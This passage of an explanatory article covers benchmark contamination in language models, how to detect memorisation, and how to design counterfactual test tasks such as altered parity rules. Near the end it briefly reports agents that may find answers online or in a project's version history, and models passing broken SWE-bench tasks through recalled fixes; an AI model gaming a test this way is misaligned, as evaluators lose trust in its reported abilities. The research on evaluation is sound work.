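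The leading models may have done well because their developers had kept GSM8k out of the training data, or because they could do the arithmetic whether or not the problems were in that data. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it would be odd for the company to clean the data for just one of its models. If they are right, a model can memorise a problem that it could have solved anyway, and contamination then doesn't raise its score.

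### Common and rare versions of a task

Familiarity can affect results even if every test item is new. *Embers of autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) compared common tasks with rare ones that are just as simple. One comparison used the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. People on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers. A shift of 12 is no harder to undo, but it is more than 100 times rarer in web text.

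GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are the three most common. For each of the other shifts, it decoded less than 3 percent. A general method, such as moving each letter back by the size of the shift, would work for every shift, so GPT-4 was evidently not using one. Claude 3 did well on some of the rare shifts but was still unusually accurate at 13.

The pattern held for other pairs of tasks. All five models were better at sorting words in alphabetical order than in reverse order, which is about 150 times rarer. GPT-4 was much better at computing (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than (7/5)x + 31, which has no special use.

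How common the answer is matters as well. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of messages with a shift of 13 if the hidden text was a likely sentence, but only 13 percent if it was an unlikely string of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

In a cipher, only one output fits the input. P(input | output) should be zero for every other output, so it shouldn't matter how common the right one is. But a model's estimates are imprecise, and if its estimate for a wrong output is even slightly above zero, it can choose that output because it is much more common. For example, in a message about people's names that "were chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed".

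These models answered without first writing out their reasoning. Step-by-step prompts made GPT-4 more accurate at the ciphers, but familiarity still affected its results. Later in 2024 the same group tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before it answers. It did much better on rare versions of tasks, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely sentences to 92 percent for the most likely.

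For each pair of numbers up to 99, Sato counted how often the multiplication appears in C4, a large collection of web text, and checked whether each Qwen2.5 model got it right. The correlation between frequency and correctness fell from 0.27 in the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.04 in the largest (72 billion). Sato uses this as part of his evidence that larger models rely more on rules.

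Part of the fall comes from the larger models' high accuracy. The 72-billion-parameter model made only 141 errors on 9,801 multiplications. Even if all of them had been on the rarest multiplications, the correlation would have reached only about 0.21. The equivalent maximum for the smallest model, which made 4,412 errors, is about 0.86. The actual correlation falls from about 31 percent of the maximum in the smallest model to about 18 percent in the 72-billion model. Frequency does seem to matter less in the larger model, but the raw correlations exaggerate the change.

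### Memory in tests of real software

Contamination can also affect tests that ask a model to fix a bug in a large program, even though this takes more than recalling a short function. SWE-bench, from 2023, gives a model a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the project's code, and runs hidden tests on the model's fix. In 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 of these tasks that software engineers had reviewed. The projects, bug reports and fixes are all public, so they may be in a model's training data.

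In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave models a bug report and the project's name, without the code, and asked which file needed fixing. The best accuracy on SWE-bench Verified was 76 percent. On similar tasks from projects outside SWE-bench, no model did better than 53 percent, even though those projects included NumPy and pandas, which are also very popular.

A model familiar with a project could name the right file even if it had never seen the fix in training. Programmers who have worked for years on Django, one of the 12 projects, could often do the same. Liang and colleagues therefore also deleted the functions that the real fix had changed and asked models to write them again. Up to 35 percent of the five-token sequences in the models' code matched the real code, compared with at most 18 percent on other benchmarks. This suggests that the models had memorised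 some of the code, but not necessarily the fix, since much of each function would already have been in the project before the fix.

OpenAI found more direct evidence and stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes how GPT-5 questioned three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced details of some tasks that they could hardly have guessed. Given only one task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the text of the bug report and its complete fix.

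In one task, GPT-5.2 had to stop Django from querying its database when the username is missing. The prompt mentioned only the username, but GPT-5.2 also checked for a missing password, as the real fix does. It put the check a few lines too early, though OpenAI calls this the exact fix. Django sometimes receives the username under another name, such as "email", and looks it up in the lines that GPT-5.2's check would have skipped, so GPT-5.2's version would reject those logins. *BenchChecker* (2026), a study of how far benchmarks for bug fixing can be trusted, describes a similar problem, in which a model is wrong about where the bug is and applies the memorised fix to the wrong code.

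Memory was especially useful because many of the tests were faulty. OpenAI had engineers check 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4 percent). Some tests required a function or parameter that was not in the bug report, so a correct fix could fail. GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added it around version 4.1. If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks without such knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84 percent, and the best reported score was already 80.9 percent.

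### Hiding what is familiar

These findings show that models had memorised parts of the benchmark, but not how much this raised their scores. To measure that, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, disguised the projects without changing what their code did. They reworded the bug report, renamed files and functions, reordered functions within files, and rewrote the code around the bug. They ran the projects' own tests to check that the reordered and rewritten code still behaved as before, including the bug.

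| Model | Original score | Score with all changes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

Gemini's drop was the largest, but it was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of contamination. For the other three models, rewording the bug report lowered scores by at most 2 points, while new names lowered them by 6 to 7.4 points. Models also took more steps, over 80 percent of which went into navigating the code. In one Django task, the model reached the same fix without the familiar names, but it had to search longer and needed 217 actions instead of 37.

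New names can make code misleading as well as less familiar. Chen and colleagues' software renamed `QuerySet`, which in Django is a set of results from a database query, to `LedgerSuite`. Even a programmer who had never used Django would find the new name less helpful. To test whether the changes made the tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied them to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 tasks (17.3 percent) with or without the changes.

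This supports their view that familiarity caused most of the drop, but the sample is small. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes. A quarter of 19 would be only four or five tasks, and luck could easily hide a drop that small.

OpenAI at first recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it found fewer signs of contamination and no model that could recite a complete fix. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. By then the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. A model that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would have scored about 70 percent, so some models must have passed broken tasks. They may have memorized the fixes, or some of the tests may have accepted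 incomplete ones.

### Gains from random rewards

Contamination can also make a training method look better than it is. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues reported that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by about 21 points, compared with about 29 points for rewarding correct answers.

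Mingqi Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected contamination and gave the same Qwen2.5 model the first 60 percent of each problem's text. It completed the rest word for word 54.6 percent of the time and answered 53.6 percent of the problems correctly from the partial text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. On problems published after Qwen2.5's release, the Qwen model's rate of exact completion fell to zero.

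Wu and colleagues then repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems, and this time only accurate rewards led to steady improvement. Shao and colleagues had explained the gains differently. In their experiments, random rewards led the Qwen model to write out its reasoning as Python code more often, and its answers had already tended to be better when it did so. Both explanations may be partly right, and under either one the model learned no new mathematics from the random rewards.

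### How to detect familiarity

Most leading models are closed, which means that the developer offers access to the model but does not publish its weights or training data. This rules out several methods for outsiders:

| Method | What the tester needs | Possible on a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training data | The data | No |
| Ask the model to complete a test item | The model's answers | Yes |
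| Compare scores before and after the training cutoff | The model's answers and the dates of the problems | Yes |
| Membership inference from token probabilities | The probability the model gives to a chosen text | Rarely |
| Influence functions | The weights and the training data | No |

*Searching the data* gives the most direct evidence. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, a tool for its fully open OLMo models. Within seconds, it searches trillions of tokens of training data for long passages that match a model's answer word for word. This detects recitation well but can miss a memorized program whose variables have been renamed, as can DeepMind's search for copied code in AlphaCode's solutions. A match also doesn't prove that the model copied the passage, because many people write the same short program independently.

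Comparing the structure of programs can detect copies in which names have been changed, but it can also produce false matches. Riddell and colleagues' software gave a perfect similarity score to a program that counts the values in a list that are zero or less, although the benchmark's solution counts those that are zero or more. The method is also slow. They estimated that comparing the MBPP solutions with all the Python files in the Stack would take about 520,000 hours of processor time, so they compared only the 500 closest matches. An outsider can search the public web for a test item, but finding it shows only that the developer could have used it.

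*Asking the model to complete an item* works on any chatbot, and it provided much of the evidence about SWE-bench and MATH-500. The missing part has to be hard to guess, as in the tests of Codex with incomplete instructions. If a prompt contains the first three lines of the parity function, almost any programmer could supply `if c == "1":`, so a correct completion is weak evidence of memorization. Reproducing an exact comment or a parameter the prompt doesn't mention is much stronger evidence. The tester can also reveal the answer by accident. GPT-5 was given the real fixes when it questioned the other models, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

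A model's failure to complete a test item is weak evidence that it hasn't seen the item before. The developer may have trained the model not to recite text, or a different prompt might have produced the text. Chen and colleagues revealed each bug report piece by piece and had people judge whether the models added details missing from the prompt. The models did so for more than 65 percent of the tasks, but they recalled the actual fix or the tests for only somewhat more than 18 percent. A tester who had asked only for the fix would have missed most of the tasks that the models showed signs of having seen.

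Comparing scores on problems published before and after a model's training cutoff doesn't require the model to recite anything. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) used programming problems from two websites and found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more likely to solve pre-cutoff problems that appeared more often on GitHub, a code-sharing website, while frequency on GitHub made no clear difference for later problems. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) found that a DeepSeek model did much worse on problems from one contest site, LeetCode, that were released after about September 2023.

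Scores might drop on new problems because those problems are harder. In *LiveCodeBench*, the model whose scores dropped on newer LeetCode problems showed no such sharp drop on problems from other sites. A general rise in difficulty is therefore unlikely, though LeetCode's own problems could have become harder. Cutoff dates can also be misleading, because a developer may add newer data in a later stage of training. Even if scores stay level, the model may be relying on recall, since contest organisers often reuse old ideas.

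*Membership inference* uses the fact that training makes a text more probable to the model. Zhang and colleagues measured this for GSM8k with the average

(1/c) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

where xᵢ is the i-th token and c is the number of characters in the text. A higher value means that the model finds the text less surprising. Models that gave GSM8k higher values also tended to do worse on the new problems than on the old, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The paper's summary gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would make the link stronger.)

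Several models were exceptions. Mixtral-8x22b had the lowest value and its instruction-trained version had the highest, but their scores dropped by similar amounts. The Llemma models had high values for GSM8k, and their published training data contained a few of its problems, but their scores hardly dropped. The Math-Shepherd model had one of the largest drops despite a low value. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training on worked solutions passed on information about GSM8k without including the problems themselves.

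Text can be probable even if the model never trained on it. A standard parity function, for example, is predictable even if that exact copy wasn't in the training data. In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues tested several methods that use probability to detect training data, on models whose training data is public, and most barely did better than guessing. In some cases where a method seemed to work, the texts from inside and outside the training data came from different periods, so the method may have detected the date instead. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (2024) combined probabilities with a completion test and found strong signs of memorisation in an older model, CodeGen, but few in Llama 3.1.

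In 2023, Yonatan Oren, Nicole Meister and colleagues proposed a cleverer version that uses the order of the items in a benchmark. If the benchmark file wasn't in a model's training data, the model should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than a random one. The chance that such a model would rate the published order as more probable than all of 99 random orders is 1 in 100. The test requires the items to have no natural order, and it is unreliable when the file appeared only once in the training data. All of these methods need probabilities that most providers of closed models don't release.

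*Influence functions* estimate which training documents made an answer more likely. They ask how the model would change if one document had counted slightly more in training:

influence of document d on answer a ≈ ∇log p(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(d)

Here ∇log p(a) is the direction in which moving the weights makes the answer more probable, and ∇log p(d) is the same for the document. H describes how the training error curves as the weights change. If the two directions agree after correcting for this curvature, the document has a positive influence.

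Laura Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this to two models from the company Cohere and five million of their training documents. The most influential documents often contained the answer when the question was factual, but hardly ever when it was mathematical, such as finding the slope of a line. Many of the documents that influenced mathematical answers showed how to solve that kind of problem, with a formula or code. A document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others that used different numbers.

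This makes familiarity with a type of problem look less like cheating. If parity programs in the training data help a model to judge a new string, the model has learned a procedure from examples, as students do. But the method relies on approximations, and five million documents are a small part of the training data. The answers to some of the mathematical questions could have been in documents that Ruis and colleagues didn't include.

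### Why a clean result does not prove that a problem is new

Each method detects only one kind of trace. A search for exact text misses paraphrases, and a model may fail a completion test on an item it has memorized because the prompt didn't bring out the memory. Suppose a completion test detects 60 percent of contaminated items and never gives a false alarm. If an item had a 50 percent chance of being contaminated, a clean result lowers that chance to only 29 percent.

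Several tests that find no contamination are more convincing than one, but only if the methods fail for different reasons. For example, an exact search and a completion test can both miss a translated item. Comparing scores by date can miss it too, if the comparison uses the translation's date and the original is much older.

A new test item can also belong to a familiar type of problem. If a model were asked for the parity of a random 50-bit string, every contamination check would correctly find no contamination, even though parity is a famous task.

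## How can an evaluator build a problem the model has not met?

An evaluator who wants to separate recall from understanding has to decide what should be new: the string, the wording, the rule, or the language of the answer.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) classifies the ways exposure can inflate a score. A model may have trained on the test item itself, on the document the item was based on, on later news of an outcome it is supposed to predict, or on many items with the same pattern. It can also find the answer during the test, for example by searching the web. Keeping the test private only stops the model from training on the items themselves.

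The usual design methods also differ in what they block:

| Method | Example | What it rules out | What can still help the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh random instances | The parity of a random 50-bit string | A stored answer for that string | The parity rule |
| Renamed or obfuscated terms | A lamp that every x switches and every q leaves alone | Recognising the task by its usual words | The parity rule, if the model recognises the structure |
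| Altered problem | A 1 flips the state unless the bit before it was also a 1 | The usual answer and the usual program | Another known rule that happens to fit |
| Invented operation or language | A rule with a made-up counter | A stored solution to the whole problem | Familiar parts, such as loops |
| Problem written after the cutoff | A contest problem from last week | Training on that text | Old ideas in the new problem |
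| Private test set | A file of problems that nobody has published | Training on the file | Everything public about such problems |

### New strings and new words

New input strings are useful when the model has to execute the rule itself, but they don't help an evaluator judge a program the model wrote, because a parity function recited from memory is correct on every string.

Renaming disguises the task. In the lamp version, 11000 becomes xxqqq, and the model must say whether the lamp ends up on. A model that depended on the word "parity" or on the digits 0 and 1 would fail. But puzzles about lamps and switches are old too, and a model that recognises the structure can retrieve the usual solution. Success therefore shows that the model's knowledge of parity isn't tied to one wording, but not that the model derived the solution.

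An evaluator can change the symbols in two ways, which test different things. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models short programs in a small version of the language C, with formal rules for what each symbol does. In one version they exchanged the meanings of familiar operators, so that + subtracted and - added, which conflicts with what the models learned in training. In another they only removed a familiar cue, by replacing the operators with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which hardly any text uses. Most of the models did much worse with exchanged meanings, so habit seems to have been a bigger problem than unfamiliarity.

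Tokenizers split strange letters into more pieces, so the typical length of the simplest programs rose from 81 tokens to 142. Some of the loss in performance could therefore come from the longer input.

For parity, an evaluator could swap the meanings of the two digits, so that a 0 flips the state and a 1 leaves it alone. The answer for 11000 then becomes 1 instead of 0. But the swap only changes the answer for strings of odd length. In a string of even length, the number of 0s is odd exactly when the number of 1s is, so a model that ignored the new rule would still get every answer right.

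### Changing the rule

The best-known account of altered problems is *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which treats a task as a function f that depends on an input x and on background conditions w, so the correct answer is f_w(x). For an addition problem, w includes the convention that numbers are in base 10. Ordinary tests vary only x, whereas Wu and colleagues changed w, for instance by using base 9. A model with a general procedure should do about equally well on the original and altered versions if they are equally hard.

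One of their 11 tasks used an imaginary language, ThonPy, which is Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. For example, `"11000"[2]` is the third character, 0, in Python but the second character, 1, in ThonPy. The models had to write ThonPy programs and predict the output of given programs.

An evaluator can alter parity in a similar way. Under rule A, a 1 flips the state unless the bit before it was also a 1. On 11000, the first 1 flips the state from 0 to 1, and the remaining bits leave it unchanged. Rule A therefore gives 1, while parity gives 0.

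The two rules agree on 20 of the 32 five-bit strings, so a model that ignored the change and computed parity would score 62.5 percent, which looks like partial success. The evaluator should therefore look separately at the other 12 strings, which have an odd number of neighbouring pairs of 1s. On these, a model that follows rule A scores 12, a guesser averages 6 and a model that sticks to parity scores 0. A score far below half suggests that the model is not guessing, because a guesser would get all 12 wrong only once in 4,096 attempts.

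The 20 strings on which the rules agree are still worth including, because a model that always gave the opposite of parity would get the other 12 right and only these 20 wrong.

Rule A has a less obvious weakness. It flips the state once for each unbroken run of 1s, so its answer is simply the parity of the number of runs. Statisticians have long counted runs to check whether a sequence is random, and a Python programmer can write the whole rule in one line:

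```python
("0" + s).count("01") % 2
```

Rule A agrees or disagrees with parity depending on whether the number of neighbouring pairs of 1s is even or odd. This pattern is also known, and mathematicians have studied it as the Rudin–Shapiro sequence since the 1950s.

Rule A prevents a model from succeeding by reciting the parity program. But if a model writes the one-line version, an evaluator can't tell whether it noticed the connection with runs itself or had seen the trick in training. Wu and colleagues had a similar difficulty when they asked models for notes of famous melodies in unusual keys. A model could recall the melody in its usual key and then shift the note, as musicians often do. Anyone who alters a problem should first try to simplify the new version, because the simpler description may match an old problem.

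### Inventing a rule

Rule B is harder to reduce to something familiar. A 1 flips the state and adds one to a counter, and a 0 flips the state only when the counter is a positive multiple of 3. The state and the counter both start at 0. On 11101 it works like this:

| Bit | Counter | Does the state flip? | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | Yes | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | Yes | 1 |
| 0 | 3 | Yes, because the counter is 3 | 0 |
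| 1 | 4 | Yes | 1 |

Rule B gives 1, while parity gives 0 because there are four 1s. A correct program is only slightly longer than the one for parity:

```python
def rule_b(s):
    p = 0
    ones = 0
    for c in s:
        if c == "1":
            p = 1 - p
            ones += 1
        elif ones > 0 and ones % 3 == 0:
            p = 1 - p
    return p
```

A shorter way to state the rule is to count the 1s, add the number of 0s that have a positive multiple of three 1s before them, and take the parity of the total. This total has no common name, and a search for it would probably find nothing, but nobody can prove that it has never appeared anywhere.

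On short strings, however, rule B is a worse test than rule A. It differs from parity on only four five-bit strings (11010, 10110, 01110 and 11101), because the counter has to reach 3 before a 0 can matter. A model that computed parity would score 87.5 percent. The overlap shrinks as the strings get longer:

| Length of string | Parity agrees with rule A | Parity agrees with rule B |
|---|---|---|
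| 5 bits | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| 10 bits | 51.6% | 64.0% |
| 20 bits | 50.0% | 51.7% |

The evaluator can use longer strings or include more strings on which the rules differ. Choosing the strings this way is better than making them longer, because longer strings also make execution harder.

Rule B is also limited as a test of writing code because its description is almost a program already. Someone who knows Python can translate it phrase by phrase without having to find a method. A correct program would show that the model could follow a new description without a stored solution, but not that it could devise an algorithm. To test that, the evaluator could choose a problem where the method isn't obvious and describe only the desired result.

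An evaluator can also use an unfamiliar programming language instead of a new rule. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five languages invented mainly for amusement. In one, Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any effect. In another, Shakespeare, programs take the form of a play. GitHub had 684,596 projects tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare.

The benchmark has 80 ordinary problems, such as adding two numbers or checking parentheses. As a baseline, Sharma and Chopra also gave the models these problems in Python and JavaScript. The best models solved every problem in these familiar languages, so the difficulty of the problems does not explain their failures in the other languages.

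But the unfamiliar languages are also harder to use than Python. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of numbers and change them one step at a time, and even experienced programmers find it laborious. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that these languages are hard by design. A low score could come from lack of practice, the difficulty of the language, or both. ThonPy avoids most of this problem because it changes one convention and leaves the rest of Python alone.

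### New dates and private files

*LiveCodeBench* is designed to test each model on problems newer than its training data. Its developers collect problems from three programming contest sites, LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and record when each one appeared. They test a model only on problems released after its training cutoff, or after the model's release date if its cutoff is unpublished.

Another advantage of contest problems is that thousands of people attempt them, so unclear wording and wrong answers tend to come to light. The sites also rate each problem's difficulty, and the developers used these ratings to leave out problems that were probably too hard for any model at the time. They excluded problems with several acceptable answers too, because these are hard to grade automatically. The problems have about 17 tests on average. Where a site's own tests were not available, the developers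 used GPT-4 Turbo to write programs that generate suitable inputs.

A collection of dated problems needs constant additions. *USA* (2026), a study of how to train language agents, used the sixth release of the benchmark, which has 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. None of those problems is new to a model with a training cutoff after April 2025.

A new contest problem can also reuse an old method, so a recent date doesn't guarantee a new idea. Angulo and colleagues regard this as a different threat from leaked problems, because the model may know the pattern without having seen the problem.

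Private test sets have the same limitation. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a secret genomics test written from published case reports. Even if the questions never leak, the model may have trained on the reports. Similarly, keeping a file of bit strings and their parities secret would protect very little. Secrecy matters far more for rule B, because a single published solution could enter the training data of later models.

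Keeping a test secret from the companies that run closed models is difficult, because the evaluator has to send them the questions. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation, keeps its scored items private and publishes its methods, results and some unscored examples. For some models, though, its developers have to send the private items under the provider's standard terms.

### Familiar and new, writing and executing

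A new rule can show whether a model depends on recall, but a model might also fail on it because it can't carry out the steps. To separate these explanations, the evaluator can vary both the rule and the task:

| | Write a program | Execute the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Parity (familiar) | Write a function that computes parity | Give the parity of 11101 |
| Rule B (new) | Write a function that computes rule B | Give the result of rule B on 11101 |

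The prompt should describe both rules in the same way. If it uses the word "parity" in the first row but spells out every step in the second, the rows differ in wording as well as familiarity. *LiveCodeBench* also separates writing code from executing it. In one task the model receives a program and must predict its output, and in another it receives only the problem statement and must work out the answer for a given input. But its problems don't come in matched pairs of familiar and new ones.

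These are the most informative patterns:

| Write parity | Execute parity | Write rule B | Execute rule B | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High | The model can follow a new rule in both forms |
| High | Low | High | Low | The model can turn a rule into code but has trouble executing it |
| High | High | Low | Low | The model relies on familiarity, or rule B is too hard |
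| High | Low | Low | Low | The model probably recalled the parity program |
| High | High | High | Low | The model can code new rules but executes only familiar or simple ones |

The comparison between the two writing tasks matters most for judging what a parity program shows. If a model writes both programs equally well, it may still have recalled the parity program, but it evidently didn't need to. If it can write only the parity program, recall becomes the leading explanation.

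Comparing the two execution tasks is harder. A model that succeeds on parity and fails on rule B may have practised parity, or it may have lost track of the counter. If it does badly on both, the evaluator learns little about familiarity, because both scores may be close to guessing. Using shorter strings or allowing chain of thought in both rows would help in that case.

If a model executes rule B well and writes a correct parity program, but its program for rule B is marked wrong, the evaluator should suspect the grading. For example, the grader might reject a correct function because of its name.

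### Checking that the rule was clear

A model can fail an altered problem because it misunderstood the new rule or didn't notice that anything had changed. Wu and colleagues therefore added a *counterfactual comprehension check*, a much easier question whose answer depends on the altered condition. For addition in base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. A model that says 19 comes after 18 is still working in base 10.

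For rule B, the evaluator could ask: "The state is 1, the counter is 3 and the next bit is 0. What is the new state?" The answer is 0, but someone thinking of parity would say 1. Another question should cover a 0 at the start of the string, because the word "positive" is easy to overlook. If a model answers these questions correctly but fails on whole strings, the wording probably did not cause the failure.

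The wrong options in a multiple-choice check have to be plausible. Thimmaiah and colleagues asked models to match formal rules with descriptions in plain English, using 200 questions for each task and version. They took the wrong options from closely related rules where possible. If the right option had been about addition and the others about loops, a model could have found it by looking for a plus sign.

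The answer key needs checking too, because fewer people have tried a new problem than an old one. In a discussion of *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, an essay about whether language models can reason in general, a reader complained about a published planning test. One problem required a 14-day trip with 5 days in Bucharest, 4 in London and 7 in Reykjavik, but those stays add up to 16 days. The trip fits into 14 only if each of the two travel days counts for both cities, which the reader found unnatural. To check the answers for rule B, two people can write the program independently and compare the results on every string of up to 20 bits.

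### Making the two rules equally hard

A lower score on rule B than on parity doesn't show that the model relies on familiarity, because rule B is harder. A machine that computes parity needs two states, one for rule A needs four, and one for rule B needs seven. Rule B needs one state for as long as the counter is 0, when the answer is always 0, and six more because each of the counter's three remainders on division by 3 can occur with either of two answers.

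It is impossible to invent a new rule as simple as parity, because a two-state machine that reads bits has four transitions, each of which can lead to either state, so there are only 16 possible sets of transitions. Most of these do something trivial, such as remembering the last bit. It makes more sense to choose a harder familiar task, although matching two tasks in one respect often makes them differ in another. For example, finding the remainder after dividing the number of 1s by 7 also takes seven states, but it has seven possible answers, so guessing would score about 14.3 percent instead of 50.

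Wu and colleagues acknowledge this problem even for addition. Base 11 has an extra digit to learn, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. They suggest that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist.

A hidden extra step in a new problem can be more serious than a slight difference in difficulty. GPT-3 and GPT-4 did badly when researchers tested them on letter puzzles that used a shuffled alphabet. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) argues that these puzzles also required precise counting, because a model has to work out each letter's position to move two places along an unfamiliar alphabet. When GPT-4 could run code to find the positions, it did about as well as people, so it had apparently understood the analogy but been unable to count reliably.

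The best way to compare the difficulty of the two versions is to give both to people. If people also score 10 points lower on rule B than on parity, a 10-point drop for a model is not evidence that it relies especially on recall. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) made this comparison for letter puzzles, giving people and models the same invented alphabets. Wu and colleagues made no such comparison, but they suspected that people might do worse on altered tasks under time pressure and could adapt given enough time.

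The conditions have to be comparable, so a person with pencil and paper should be compared with a model that can write out its steps. People may also find a task hard for reasons that don't affect a model, such as boredom after many strings, so equal human scores support the claim of equal difficulty but don't prove it.

### Hidden inputs and fixed tools

The evaluator should run each program on inputs that were not in the prompt, to catch code that works only for the examples. The number and choice of inputs matter. For Rule B, a programmer might easily leave out `ones > 0` and write only `ones % 3 == 0`. In Python `0 % 3` is 0, so this version wrongly flips the state for every leading 0 in a string.

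The faulty program gives the right answer for 11101 and for every other string that starts with 1. It fails only when a string starts with an odd number of 0s, which is true of about a third of random strings. Six random tests would miss the mistake about 9 percent of the time. With 17 tests, the average in *LiveCodeBench*, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. Including a few strings that start with a single 0 is safer still.

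The evaluator must also decide beforehand which tools the model can use. If the model can run Python, it can execute rule B by writing a program, so the two columns of the design measure almost the same thing. Similarly, when Wu and colleagues asked models to write code that draws rotated objects, they banned functions such as `rotate`, which would have let a model draw the usual picture and turn it.

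Tools can change what a test measures in ways its designers don't expect. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave *EsoLang-Bench* problems to AI agents that could edit files and run code. The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck code instead of writing it themselves. When Sharma and colleagues banned this, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 27 of 80 problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79.

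Both results are useful. The test measures how well an agent can write an unfamiliar language directly when the ban is in place. Lifting the ban changes the test to one of whether the agent can find a way to complete the task, which is closer to what an employer would care about. An evaluator who chose between the two after looking at the scores could support almost any conclusion.

An agent with internet access may also find the answers online. It can find them on the computer where the test runs too, for example in a project's version history. Angulo and colleagues point out that nobody can certify in advance that a benchmark is safe from this, since it depends on what a particular model does in a particular run. They recommend reading the record of each run as well as cutting off access.

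### How many problems are enough

Suppose a model solves 90 percent of the familiar problems and 80 percent of the new ones, with n independent problems in each group. The 95 percent margin of error for the difference is approximately

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / n + 0.8 × 0.2 / n).

| Problems in each group | Difference | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 points | ± 14 points |
| 200 | 10 points | ± 7 points |
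| 400 | 10 points | ± 5 points |

With 200 problems in each group, the true difference is probably between 3 and 17 points, which is enough to conclude that a difference exists but not to say much about its size. With 50 per group, the result could easily be due to chance.

The full design often needs more problems. An evaluator who wants to know whether a new rule lowers scores more for executing code than for writing it has to compare two differences. With 200 problems in each of the four groups and scores like those above, the margin of error for that comparison is about 10 points.

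To get 200 independent writing problems, an evaluator needs 200 different rules. Running one rule B program on 200 strings gives 200 tests of a single program. Having the model generate the program 200 times shows how consistently it handles rule B, not how well it handles new rules.

Software could generate unfamiliar problems by changing which bit adds to the counter, which multiples matter and whether the counter ever resets. Parity is a single problem, so the familiar group also needs others, such as majority vote, palindromes, the longest run of 1s and many other standard exercises. Comparing only parity and rule B can reveal how a particular model fails, but it can't support a general estimate.

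### When nobody can read the problem

One objection to disguised problems is that they can become unreadable. In a frequent example, researchers replaced the ordinary terms of Blocksworld, a classic planning puzzle about stacking blocks, to see whether models still solved it. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* objects that some of the new sentences were ungrammatical. In one version, an object could "feast" another, and a state of affairs was called "pain object". In another version, random strings of letters and digits replaced the words. The essay's author expected that people would find this version nearly incomprehensible too.

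The objection is fair, and it applies more to failures than to successes. A model that solves the unreadable version didn't depend on the familiar words, but one that fails may have been hindered by either the missing familiarity or the bad prose. Human scores on the disguised version would help separate these causes. So would a grammatical disguise, such as a problem about lamps and switches that avoids the word "parity" but is still easy to read.

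Random names aren't always the worst choice, however. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) replaced the terms in the rules of 35 games with numbered placeholders such as "term1", unrelated dictionary words, or random strings. All three made the models somewhat less accurate at working out what would happen after several moves, but random strings did the least harm. Unlike a dictionary word, a random string has no meaning to mislead the model. Formal game rules also keep their structure when the names change, while an English sentence may not.

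Disguising a problem can also change it by accident. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) had two computer science students check that complicated versions of logic problems were equivalent to the originals. In one example from the students' instructions, the original is "Humans are mammals", and the complicated version denies that, if something is not an animal, then some human is not a mammal.

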